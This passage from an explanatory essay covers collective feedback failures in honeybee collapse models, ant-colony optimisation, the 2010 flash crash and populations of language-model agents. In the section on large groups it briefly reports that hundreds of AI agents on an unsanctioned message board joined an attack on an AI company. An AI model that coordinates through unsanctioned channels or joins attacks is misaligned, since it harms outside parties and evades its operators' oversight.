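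In the model, the collapse meets the third condition for a collective failure, because the interaction between bees makes the losses fatal. It is less clear whether the colony has a better alternative. The model leaves out food, and in the colony with the 26-day wait only 9% of bees would be foraging. A real colony might save its nurses this way and then starve.

Khoury and colleagues compared the model with four real colonies in which earlier researchers had recorded foraging ages and lifespans. The predicted age at first foraging was within two days of the observed age in three colonies and six days too low in the fourth. Predicted lifespans were too long in three of the four, as expected, since the model assumes that no hive bee dies. These foragers died at daily rates between 0.11 and 0.16, so the comparison supports the model under fairly normal conditions but doesn't test the threshold.

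### One stable size at each death rate

The basic model has a threshold but no hysteresis. Breda and colleagues show that each death rate has only one stable colony size, whatever the colony's history. When the death rate is below the threshold, that size is above zero, and any colony with some bees left will return to it.

This happens because small colonies in the model rear more new adults per bee. A colony reduced to 1,000 bees would rear about 71 new adults a day. If m returned to 0.10, it would lose only about 28 foragers a day and would eventually grow back to 44,100. The model colony starts to recover as soon as its foragers stop dying so fast, whereas ants may stay on an old trail long after a better one opens.

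The same feature makes the model colony decline too slowly at the end. With m at 0.40, a colony of 20,000 bees shrinks by about 4% a day, but one of 1,000 shrinks by only about 1%. To fall from 20,000 bees to 1,000 in three weeks, a real colony would have to lose about 13% a day. The simulated colonies took about 200 days to approach zero, and Khoury and colleagues acknowledged that this did not match colony collapse disorder.

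Researchers have suggested several reasons why a small colony might fail faster. It can't keep its brood warm, and a stressed colony may eat its larvae. Sometimes the queen and the remaining workers abandon the hive.

### A minimum size and the role of food

*How Hives Collapse* (Dennis and Kemp, 2016) models a colony in which having more adult bees increases recruitment and reduces deaths. This produces an Allee effect, in which a population grows faster per individual as it gets larger. If the effect is strong, a colony below a minimum size loses bees faster than it can replace them. In good conditions this minimum is low, and large colonies stay large and send out swarms.

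A change to Khoury and colleagues' model shows what difference a minimum size makes. Replace the number of new adults with

L × N²/(13,500² + N²)

so that small colonies rear fewer new adults per bee. This is an illustration and is simpler than Dennis and Kemp's model. The value 13,500 keeps the threshold at 0.355, so that the two versions are easy to compare.

| Daily forager death rate | Steady size, basic model | Steady size, changed model | Minimum size, changed model |
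|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 44,100 | 68,500 | 2,700 |
| 0.24 | 8,500 | 29,200 | 6,200 |
| 0.30 | 3,300 | 22,000 | 8,300 |
| 0.35 | 260 | 15,500 | 11,700 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the changed model, as foragers die faster, the steady colony size falls and the minimum size needed for survival rises, until the two meet at about 13,500 bees and disappear. The colony still has more than 13,000 bees just before it fails, so a beekeeper might see little sign of danger. In the basic model, the colony shrinks towards zero as the forager death rate, m, approaches the threshold.

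The changed model is also bistable and has hysteresis, so a colony can recover or die at the same death rate, depending on how far it has already shrunk. Suppose a colony of 29,200 bees has a stable death rate of 0.24, which then rises to 0.40. The colony recovers if the rate returns to 0.24 while it still has 10,000 bees, but dies if its population has already dropped to 5,000.

The decline now also speeds up as the colony shrinks. At a death rate of 0.40, the colony loses about 1% of its bees a day when it has 20,000, and between 7% and 8% when it has 1,000. This is closer to what beekeepers describe, and it happens because small colonies have difficulty rearing brood, without any change in how young foragers perform.

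The best experimental support for an Allee effect comes from bumblebees. In *Chronic sublethal stress causes bee colony failure*, colonies failed after sustained exposure to pesticide doses too low to kill individual bees. The researchers compared several models with data from the failing colonies and inferred both an Allee effect and a critical level of stress. This evidence is indirect, and even less direct for honeybees, whose colonies are much larger. A better test would start otherwise similar honeybee colonies at different sizes and record which ones died.

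*Modelling Food and Population Dynamics in Honey Bee Colonies* (Khoury, Barron and Myerscough, 2013) added brood and stored food to the earlier model. Food affects how many young bees survive to adulthood and how soon hive bees start foraging. Losing foragers can therefore harm the colony both because less food comes in and because hunger sends more young bees out to forage.

In *Mathematical Modeling of Population Dynamics of Pollinators*, the colony still has a critical forager death rate, but stored food makes it more resilient. *A mathematical model of honey bee colony dynamics* extends this work by treating pollen and nectar separately. At a forager death rate of 0.10, both stores grew quickly from zero, and brood survival then depended mainly on the number of hive bees.

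Hives emptied by colony collapse disorder still contain food, so starvation alone can't explain the collapse, but a shortage earlier in the season could have weakened the bees. *Honey Bee Workers That Are Pollen Stressed as Larvae Become Poor Foragers* reports that workers raised in colonies short of pollen began foraging at a younger age, foraged for fewer days, and were more likely to die after just one day outside.

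### Tracking early foragers

Early foragers might do badly because they are young, or because the stress that sent them out had already made them ill. In *Rapid behavioral maturation accelerates failure of stressed honey bee colonies*, Perry, Søvik and colleagues (2015) separated these explanations by changing the mix of ages in experimental colonies, since a colony with too few older bees sends out young bees even when they are healthy.

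The researchers fitted thousands of bees with radio tags and tracked their flights for life. Bees that started foraging early made far fewer foraging trips and were more likely to die on their first flights. This supports the third step of the proposed loop, although an unusual mix of ages could have affected the bees in other ways.

Perry and colleagues then built a model in which chronically high forager deaths made the foragers younger and younger. The deaths of these young foragers sped up the final decline and left colonies with brood and food but few adults, as in colony collapse disorder. The sudden collapse was a result of the model, while the experiment had measured how individual bees performed. The researchers did not observe the whole process in the tagged colonies.

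Inexperience may explain some of the early foragers' poor performance. *Honey bees increase their foraging performance and frequency of pollen trips* found that the most experienced foragers were the most efficient. Any replacement forager will therefore bring in less food at first, even if she starts at the normal age, and a colony whose foragers die young has few experienced foragers.

Studies of particular stresses give a mixed picture:

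- **Virus:** In an experiment that Bee Culture's *Found in Translation* describes, bees injected with a non-lethal dose started foraging younger, flew for three fewer days and lived nearly five days less than healthy bees. They were also twice as likely to die before they reached foraging age.
- **Mites:** *Balancing Varroa management and honey bee resilience* compared colonies under different mite pressure. Bees in the colonies with more mites started foraging earlier and stopped earlier, but foraged for as long as the others.
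- **Pesticide:** Treated bees in *Accelerated abdominal lipid depletion from pesticide treatment alters honey bee pollen foraging* lost body fat faster and changed how they collected pollen, but did not start foraging any earlier.

The mite result fits poorly with the loop, which requires early foragers to die after fewer days of foraging. These bees instead spent less time in the hive. That still harms the colony, because they had less time to care for brood, but it would not make forager deaths accelerate.

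Young bees can also die before they become foragers. *Stress drives premature hive exiting behavior that leads to death* reports that some stressed bees leave the hive before they can fly, then die outside the entrance. It proposes adding these deaths to models of collapse such as Perry and colleagues'. *Honeybee lifespan* analysed flight records from two places and found that half of the tracked bees never became foragers. Many deaths seemed to occur around the bees' first flights, which they make to learn the area.

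These early deaths undermine the assumption that bees die only as foragers. Breda and colleagues changed the 2011 model so that some bees die soon after becoming adults. By their formula, the threshold falls from 0.355 to 0.304 if 10% die this way, to 0.257 if 20% do, and to 0.139 if half do. At 0.139, even a colony whose foragers lived for the normal 6.5 days would collapse.

Healthy colonies survive, so the values in the model can't all be right. The last figure exaggerates the problem, because many of the tracked bees lived long enough to work in the hive first. Still, it is more believable that a threshold exists than that it falls at exactly 2.8 days of foraging.

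### The causes of the 2025 losses

Early in 2025, commercial beekeepers preparing colonies to pollinate California's almond trees again reported severe losses. The Honey Bee Health Coalition's *New Data Confirm Catastrophic Honey Bee Colony Losses* put the losses at 1.6 million colonies between June 2024 and March 2025, with commercial beekeepers losing 62% of their colonies on average.

Government scientists collected samples in January, while many colonies were still collapsing. They sampled six commercial operations, which together managed nearly 184,000 colonies, or about 7% of US hives, according to Growing Produce's *New Research Shines Light on What’s Behind Honey Bee Losses*.

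*Viruses and vectors tied to honey bee colony losses* reports unusually high levels of deformed wing virus and acute bee paralysis virus, both spread by the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor*. All the mites the scientists collected were resistant to amitraz, which beekeepers rely on to kill them.

High virus levels in a dying colony could result from its weakness. The scientists therefore isolated viruses from sick, shaking bees and gave them to other bees, which developed the same symptoms. This is good evidence that the viruses could kill bees, and the scientists called them a likely "end-stage cause" of colony death. They did not rule out a significant role for poor nutrition or farm chemicals.

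Resistance to amitraz does less to explain which colonies died. UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture division, notes that mites from surviving colonies carried the same genetic markers. Resistance may have let mites multiply across the whole industry, while differences in virus levels, food or colony size decided which hives failed.

Field studies of neonicotinoids, a common group of insecticides, have contradicted one another. Breda and colleagues suggest that the insecticides' effect depends on whether bees also carry deformed wing virus. The virus weakens the immune response that normally controls it, which lets it multiply further. In their model of a single bee's health, this positive feedback can create two stable states, so similar bees exposed to the same insecticide may live for very different lengths of time.

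They tested part of this with caged bees. Bees that had swallowed the virus as larvae lived for a median of 10 days, compared with 18 days for untreated bees. Their lifespans also varied more, with the middle half spanning 12 days, compared with five for untreated bees. The wider spread fits the model but doesn't prove that there are two states, since differences in how well the larvae resisted infection could also produce it.

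Breda and colleagues also point to a large field study in which neonicotinoids seemed to harm honeybees in the United Kingdom, where mites were common, but had positive effects in Germany, where mites were rare. But the two countries differ in many other ways. If mites explain the difference, it may be a mistake to ask whether mites or pesticides killed a colony, because the harm from one depends on the other.

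### What the loss surveys measure

Auburn University's *U.S. Beekeeping Survey reveals highest honey bee colony losses during 2024-2025* reports a record estimated loss of 55.6% in the main annual survey for the year to April 2025. This is lower than the industry figure of 62%, partly because the survey covers a different period and includes hobbyists.

Losses fell the following year. Giacobino, Steinhauer and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Results from the 2025-2026 US Beekeeping Survey*, estimate that beekeepers lost 39.9% of their colonies between April 2025 and April 2026 (95% confidence interval 30.1% to 53.1%), close to the 15-year average of 42.3%. Winter losses were 30.3%, also close to average.

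Beekeepers can replace lost colonies by dividing some of the survivors or buying new ones, so a loss rate of 40% does not mean that the number of colonies fell by 40%. The United States had about 2.41 million honey-producing colonies in 2025, the lowest number since 2008, when it had 2.3 million.

The survey also counts dead colonies regardless of cause, so it can't show how many collapsed through early foraging. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) separately counts colonies lost with the symptoms of colony collapse disorder, and its 2026 report gives 93,770, down 18%. But these symptoms describe what a beekeeper finds at the end, and several processes could leave an empty hive with food in it.

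The same report lists *Varroa* mites as the most common source of stress in every quarter of 2025. They affected 28.3% of colonies from January through March 2025 and 21.8% in the same months of 2026. Lamas and Evans (2024) also conclude that mites and the viruses they spread play a primary role in colony losses.

### What starts a decline and what speeds it up

Mites and viruses are the best-supported explanation for why bees began to die in 2025. The early-foraging loop could explain why some colonies then declined so fast. Virus tests can't confirm or rule this out, because they don't show when bees started to forage or how long they lived afterwards. In some colonies, the viruses may have killed so many bees directly that the loop made little difference.

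Researchers could test whether early foraging adds to the losses by exposing similar colonies to the same stress and delaying foraging in half of them, perhaps with extra ethyl oleate. If all the colonies had enough food and those with delayed foraging lasted longer, early foraging must have been adding to the losses. If they died just as quickly, the stress alone would be enough to explain the collapse.

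The distinction also affects treatment, because several proposed measures do not kill mites. Washington University's account of the tagging study mentions "rescue packages" for sick colonies, and Macquarie University's *Ecology bee behaviour sees colonies collapse* (2015) mentions extra feeding. Khoury and colleagues recommended keeping young bees in the hive for longer and increasing brood production.

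In the model with a minimum size, a colony whose foragers die at a daily rate of 0.40 will fail no matter how many bees a beekeeper adds. If mite treatment lowers the rate to 0.24, a colony of 4,000 bees will still fail because it is below the minimum of 6,200. Adding 3,000 bees after the treatment would save it.

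## Feedback failures among artificial agents, from the 1990s to 2026

Since the early 1990s, programmers have used simulated ants to search for good solutions to difficult problems. They can rewrite the rules these ants follow, which a beekeeper can't do for the bees in a failing colony. According to *Ant colony optimization*, the main inspiration for these programs was the choice rule that Deneubourg and colleagues fitted to ants on a bridge. The programs inherited the real ants' tendency to settle on an early find.

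### Search programs that settle too early

Ant System, the first of these programs, tackled the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Each simulated ant builds a trip one city at a time. Stützle and Hoos (2000), in *MAX–MIN Ant System*, explain that the chance of choosing a particular city next is proportional to

pheromone^α / distance^β

Here "pheromone" is the amount on the link to that city, and α and β set how strongly pheromone and distance affect the choice. Let α be 1 and β be 2. If one city is 10 kilometres away on a link with 1 unit of pheromone, and another is 20 kilometres away on a link with 8 units, their attractions are 0.01 and 0.02, so the ant goes to the farther city two times in three.

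Once every ant has finished its trip, some of the pheromone evaporates, and each ant adds pheromone to the links it used. The shorter its trip, the more it adds. This positive feedback concentrates the search on links that have appeared in short trips.

Ant System gave encouraging results with up to 75 cities but did poorly on larger problems. An early improvement gave extra pheromone to the best trip found so far. Too much extra pheromone made the program stagnate, meaning that all the ants built the same trip repeatedly and could no longer find a better one.

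The constant k in the rule for real ants gives even an unmarked branch some attraction. Ant System has no such constant. If 2% of the pheromone evaporates after each round of trips, a link that no ant uses loses half its pheromone in 34 rounds and 99.9% in about 340, by which point the ants hardly ever try it.

Stützle and Hoos made three changes. Only one ant adds pheromone after each round, usually the one with the shortest trip. The program keeps the amount of pheromone on each link between a minimum and a maximum. Every link starts at the maximum, so the ants explore widely at first.

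The floor does more than the ceiling to prevent stagnation, because it guarantees that ants will sometimes try a neglected link. The ceiling adds less because evaporation already limits how strong a link can become, and Stützle and Hoos set the ceiling at an estimate of that limit.

To set the floor, they decided how often an ant should rebuild the best trip exactly once the search has settled. For 100 cities and a chance of 5%, their formula puts the floor at about 1/1,600 of the ceiling. An ant then departs from the best trip at about 3 choices in 100, so 19 trips out of 20 contain something different. (The formula ignores distance, which also affects the choice.)

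The table shows how much longer the program's trips were, on average, than the shortest possible trip. The percentages in the headings are the chances of rebuilding the best trip exactly, and a lower chance means a higher floor.

| Number of cities | No floor | Floor set for 5% | Floor set for 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.43% | 0.43% | 0.59% |
| 100 | 0.43% | 0.26% | 0.29% |
| 198 | 1.70% | 1.09% | 1.55% |

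Stützle and Hoos write that the floor improved the average in every problem, but their results for 51 cities don't support this. The gains in the other problems are small, partly because the version without a floor was already good. That version let pheromone evaporate slowly, which also delays stagnation. In another test, faster evaporation led to good trips sooner, but slower evaporation led to better ones in long runs.

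Whether a floor keeps the search open also depends on α, which sets the strength of feedback. Matthews (2008) reports in *Improved Lower Limits for Pheromone Trails in Ant Colony Optimization* that programs with the recommended limits still stagnate when α is above 1. The 100-city example suggests why. With α at 2, a link at the floor has about 1/2,600,000 of the attraction of a link at the ceiling, and ants rebuild the exact best trip about 99.8% of the time.

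The feedback loop in these programs is written into the code, so nobody has to infer it. Stützle and Hoos could also change one rule at a time and compare the results.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Programs can also trap one another when different companies wrote them. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission published the official account in CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). An edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) describes a loop in the market for E-Mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index:

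1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and hold little for long, probably bought the first of these contracts. They soon began selling to reduce their holdings.
3. Their trading added to the volume, so the selling program sold faster.
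4. Other buyers could not keep up, and high-frequency traders began passing the same contracts back and forth while the price fell.

The selling program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts. That is often reasonable, but volume also rises when traders keep reselling the same contracts. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings.

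Resales were essential to this loop. If the program sold 1,000 contracts and nobody resold them, it would sell only 90 more in the next minute as a result. The loop could grow by itself only if each contract sold led to more than 11 trades within the minute, because 9% of 11 is about 1.

Between 2:41 p.m. and 2:45:27 p.m., the E-Mini price fell by more than 5%. Buy orders dropped to less than 1% of their morning level. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

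The original selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause and kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising rapidly. The market absorbed the larger part of the order during the recovery, so the order's size alone can't explain the crash. Other traders' reactions must have mattered too.

The pause interrupted the interaction and left the order in place, so it resembles a test of the loop, but it happened only once, and nobody can know whether buyers would have returned without it. The program was also not the only source of selling pressure. Long-term sellers together sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, while long-term buyers bought about 50,000.

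In the market for individual shares, pauses made things worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programs that stopped trading after a sudden price move. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together they removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Investors had set some of these orders in advance to sell if the price fell, which created another loop in which falling prices triggered more sales. A few shares traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

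The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, whereas the firms' own pauses left the sellers active. Regulators followed the exchange's approach in a trial rule that halted all trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

The crash meets the conditions for a collective failure fairly well. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined individual E-Mini transactions and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, so they were following their normal rules. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but worsened the price swings. A better outcome was also available, since most shares had returned to reasonable prices by about 3 p.m.

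### Language-model agents that agree on a name

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed instructions. Many newer AI agents use a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to generate replies to the text it receives. No fixed rule determines how such an agent responds to other agents, so researchers have to measure its responses.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli did this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In the main version, 24 agents use ten letters of the alphabet as names. At each step, the experimenters pick two agents at random, and each chooses a letter without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

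Before each choice, the agent receives the rules and a record of its last five games, including the letters both players chose and the points it won or lost. The instructions don't mention a wider group. An agent therefore has a reason to match its current partner but none to make the whole population agree.

The populations still agreed on a letter. Several letters were about equally common at first, then one quickly took over. With three of the four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the population had agreed by round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed in about the same number of rounds, and populations that could choose from all 26 letters also agreed.

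This is symmetry breaking but not a collective failure, since every letter earns the same reward. More worryingly, some letters won much more often than others, so the winner was not decided by chance alone.

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, because single agents with no record of earlier games already preferred it. The group's choice in this case mostly reflected its members' individual preferences, as can happen with cockroaches under a shelter.

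### How a group acquires a bias its members lack

Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, to find out whether a bias could arise without individual preferences. They asked Llama 3.1 agents with no record of earlier games to choose 10,000 times. The agents chose M 50.8% of the time, a difference from half that chance could explain, but populations of these agents still favoured M.

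The researchers then traced the bias through the agents' first few games. Agents almost always kept their letter after matching their partner's and switched to the other letter after failing to match. After one game these responses were nearly symmetrical, and M's share was 48.7%.

The symmetry broke after two games, mainly among agents that had failed both times. An agent that played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time, matching its last partner. With the letters swapped, it matched its last partner by choosing Q only 45% of the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would match its last partner equally often in both cases.

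Across the eight most likely records of two games, agents had a 56.3% chance of choosing M. Nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50% came from agents that had failed in both games. So a preference that was undetectable in agents with no record appeared once they had a particular kind of record, which they could get only by playing others.

The game then amplifies the difference. If two agents each have a 56.3% chance of choosing M, they match on M about 32% of the time and on Q about 19%. M therefore produces two-thirds more successes than Q, although agents choose it only slightly more often. Agents almost always repeat a letter that worked, so M becomes still more common.

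This is unusually direct evidence of a positive feedback loop. Ashery and colleagues measured how agents respond to each kind of record, tested agents without any record, and observed whole populations converge. The model treats Q and M differently after two failures, and they could show how this difference spreads without explaining its cause.

The researchers conclude that developers should test AI systems in groups as well as one at a time. An ordinary test of one agent that starts with no record would have missed the preference for M. A preference for one letter is harmless, and the study doesn't show that groups of agents acquire harmful biases in the same way. They suggest repeating the experiment with conventions about gender and race.

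### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Once a population agreed on a letter, it normally kept using it. To test how stable this was, Ashery and colleagues started populations in which every agent's record showed only the agreed letter. They then added committed agents, which always played the other letter.

If there were enough committed agents, the rest switched to their letter. With fewer, the population settled into a mixture, because the committed agents never switched. Earlier theoretical estimates of the required minority ranged from 10% to 40% of a group, and an experiment with people had found about 25%.

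For the language models, the share of committed agents needed to replace the established letter ranged from 2% in Llama 3 populations of 48 (one agent) to 67% in Llama 2 populations of 24 (16 agents, a majority). Replacing the letter that a model's populations favoured took more committed agents than replacing the other one.

The two extremes are not directly comparable. The Llama 3 agents received a record of three games instead of five, so a few meetings with a committed agent could fill it. For the other models, a switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time.

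Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents, so they had only one lasting state, at least for this pair of letters. Other populations were bistable, meaning they could keep either letter.

That is a necessary part of lock-in, but the game never offers a better letter after the population has agreed on another. In an experiment closer to the late-opening bridge, researchers would raise the reward for matching on the unused letter and measure how large an increase was needed to make agents switch. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying unequal rewards but did not do so here.

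All the agents in a population also used the same model and met at random. Deployed agents may run on different models and deal mainly with a few partners, which could let several conventions coexist. The four models date from 2024 or earlier, and they differed so much from one another that the percentages are a poor guide to newer models.

### Two Claude models in conversation

A feedback loop might need only two agents. In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that pairs of Claude models left to talk freely kept drifting towards the same spiritual theme. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it has run.)

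Each model's reply becomes part of the text that the other responds to, so a slight tendency towards a theme could grow with every exchange. But both models had the same training, and either might have drifted to that theme alone. The repeated drift to a common end point therefore does not establish the cause.

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by pairing Claude with a partner that keeps to ordinary subjects, or by having one model continue a text alone. If the drift were much weaker in both cases, the exchange between the two models would be the likely cause. It would still be hard to call this a collective failure, since the models had no task and so there was no better outcome they failed to reach.

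### Large groups outside controlled experiments

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The number of agents on the board grew, but OpenAI was also launching new batches of agents at the time, so the growth alone does not show that agents recruited one another.

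The largest public record of agents interacting comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, much as people do on the discussion site Reddit. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents, up to 6 October 2026, for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*.

Attention on Moltbook is very uneven. The 0.49% of posts with 100 or more comments account for about 62% of all comments. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the rare successes to self-reinforcing cascades of engagement. This is plausible because the feed can rank posts by votes, so a post with a few early votes may appear higher, and more agents may then see it and vote for it.

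The study infers this loop from the pattern of activity and does not test it. Some posts might attract far more comments simply because they interest the agents more. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding one early vote to randomly chosen posts. If those posts went on to receive many more votes and comments than the rest, the agents would be amplifying popularity by responding to it.

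The discussions grow wider but hardly any deeper. In most, the longest chain is about three comments, and many agents reply directly to the post. This pattern doesn't fit well with each comment setting off a chain of further comments, but it would suit a process in which a high position in the feed draws agents to the original post. However, the analysis covers only discussions with fewer than 100 comments, so it leaves out the busiest ones, where a cascade should be easiest to see.

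A discussion with ten times as many comments as another has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including downvotes and the author's standing, and don't yet know the cause. If votes determine a post's position in the feed, this difference could make feedback through the ranking weaker on Moltbook than on Reddit.

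Most posts hold the agents' attention for only hours, although a few stay active for days. The researchers measured the percentage by which a post's comment count grew every half hour. Under their fitted rate of decline, this percentage after ten hours is about one-seventeenth of what it was after one hour. The data therefore show no sign of the whole population getting stuck on one post. They also include no measure of what a better use of the agents' attention would be, and a claim of collective failure would need one.

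It is also unclear how much the agents act on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having more than two million registered agents and no human users. But De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. The site had no way to check whether an account acted autonomously.

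One person could also produce a sudden crowd by giving 88 agents the same instructions, since the agents may then all comment on the same post without responding to one another. De Marzo and colleagues excluded posts flooded with spam from their activity counts, but less obvious coordination could remain. To rule that out, researchers would need to know which accounts share an operator and check whether agents with different operators still follow one another.

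## Whether insect failures predict failures in populations of AI agents

Ants and bees are a useful precedent for AI agents only if the agents influence one another. The argument from insects to agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents respond to one another's outputs.
2. The response amplifies, so one agent's output makes similar outputs from others more likely.
3. Nothing corrects the result fast enough.
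4. A population of individually sound agents can therefore settle on a bad outcome.

We can conclude from insect failures only that similar failures can happen in populations of AI agents. We can't predict how often they will happen, and even for army ants nobody knows how often mills form.

### Who makes the argument

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They warn that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and that errors acceptable in one agent can compound in a group. Their main example of a feedback loop is the 2010 flash crash. They expect faster agents to produce more such loops and leave people less time to react. They cite ants and termites only as examples of colonies doing things their members can't do alone, such as building a bridge or a mound.

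Other writers on AI agents also tend to cite insects as examples of successful coordination. They usually use the term stigmergy, which means coordinating through traces left in shared surroundings. *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) uses ant and termite colonies as models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares ant trails with the documents, code repositories and task queues that agents share.

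The case for expecting failures in AI agents therefore rests on dynamics they share with other systems, including insect colonies. Insects are mainly useful for suggesting what to measure in agents, because researchers have already worked out which conditions trap a colony and which free it.

### Evidence for the premises

Whether agents respond to one another depends on the setting. According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, votes and comments on Moltbook don't affect the bots. If so, votes there could matter mainly by changing how the feed is ranked.

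In a more controlled setting, agents clearly did respond. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) showed language-model agents the titles of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four, read their lyrics and recommended as many of them as it liked. Some populations also saw how many recommendations each song already had, and half of those saw the most recommended songs listed first.

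The counts changed what all 13 models recommended. For every model, when the list was sorted, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later share better than its appeal to agents that saw no counts did. Like the comparison between single caterpillars and groups, this result shows that the interaction changed the outcome. It is less clear that the outcome was worse, because the only standard for comparison is what the same model recommends without counts.

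The experiment also bears on the third premise. In an earlier study with people, songs' popularity matched their appeal more closely in the second half of the session than in the first in 15 of 16 populations. Among the language models, the average change in this match was close to zero with the sorted list. The comparison is loose because the people listened to and downloaded real songs. Hashemi and colleagues also note that the populations of models might still correct themselves in longer runs.

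*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) gives a mathematical condition for the second premise. It proves that a group can become permanently confident in a false belief if the belief gains strength each time it passes between members who trust one another and returns to where it started. Suppose an AI system exchanges beliefs with 100 people, and the system and each person give each other's beliefs a tenth of full weight. The system's belief returns at 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 times its original strength, which is the threshold. With any more trust, the belief grows stronger. The theorem assumes that members unknowingly count the same evidence repeatedly, and it leaves out fact-checking.

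### Four possible matches

Each insect failure has a possible counterpart among agents. The last column of the table gives an observation that would count against the match.

| Insect failure | Agent counterpart | What to measure | What would refute the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular mill | Agents that work mainly from one another's outputs | Share of their input that comes from the group, and progress on the task | A single agent gets stuck just as often |
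| Lock-in | Agents that rely on a stored early answer | Time they take to adopt a better answer | They take just as long when they can't see others using the old one |
| Split swarm | Two subgroups that act on separate local approvals | How often both start incompatible actions | Clashes are just as common when one approval covers the whole group |
| Colony collapse | Work that shifts to less able replacements | Failure rate of the replacements as work shifts | Replacements fail no more often, or their failures shift no further work |

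Endless loops are the agent failure most like an ant mill. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a program that searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for such loops, and manual review confirmed 68. But many of these loops are individual errors rather than collective failures, because they need only one agent. For example, a program may keep asking a model for a plan until it gets one in the right format.

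Hammond and colleagues tested a chain of agents instead of a loop. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer factual questions from the latest version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Since the same model did all the rewriting, the experiment can't show that a group loses more information than a single agent that keeps rewriting its own text.

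The best evidence on lock-in comes from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Sixteen agents each had four rounds to complete one job on either of two simulated servers. Server A was down for two rounds and then recovered. It could then take six jobs a round, but the status report ran two rounds behind and still listed it as down. Server B took two jobs a round throughout.

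In one test, the researchers sent every agent to B for the first two rounds, then let the 12 with unfinished jobs choose. Two models never chose A in 1,152 decisions when the instructions didn't describe how A might recover. When the instructions described this and the report showed how old its information was, one model chose A in 58% of its decisions and the other in 99%.

This failure differs from the ants' lock-in. Each agent read the same outdated report and would probably have avoided A on its own. The agents did nothing to keep the report out of date, whereas ants on a long path renew the trail that misleads them. A stored answer that ranks higher each time an agent uses it would be a closer match.

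The driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues partly resembles a split swarm. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each trained copy followed a rule that works among drivers who share it. But the models learned their rules beforehand, whereas scouts at two nest sites build up rival support during the decision. A better test would use two teams of coding agents, each able to change a shared program once three of its own members approve.

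Colony collapse has the weakest match among the failures of AI agents. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five agents that share a server and together request more computing power than it has. This overloads the server, but the example lacks the step in colony collapse where weaker workers take over from stronger ones.

AI agents could still conceivably fall into a loop like the bees'. If agents retry each task until it succeeds, an agent that fails 5% of the time needs about 1.05 attempts per task, and one that fails 40% of the time needs about 1.67. Moving all the work to the weaker agents would therefore raise the number of attempts by 58%, which could overload more agents. An operator with spare computers could break this loop by starting new copies of the better agent, while a bee colony needs three weeks to rear a worker.

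### How agents differ from insects

**Reasoning and memory.** An agent may be able to think about what its group is doing, which an ant can't, and this seems to make herding less likely. In the song experiment, models that scored higher on a general index of ability strayed less from their independent choices, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. But lower susceptibility did not guarantee that a population corrected itself.

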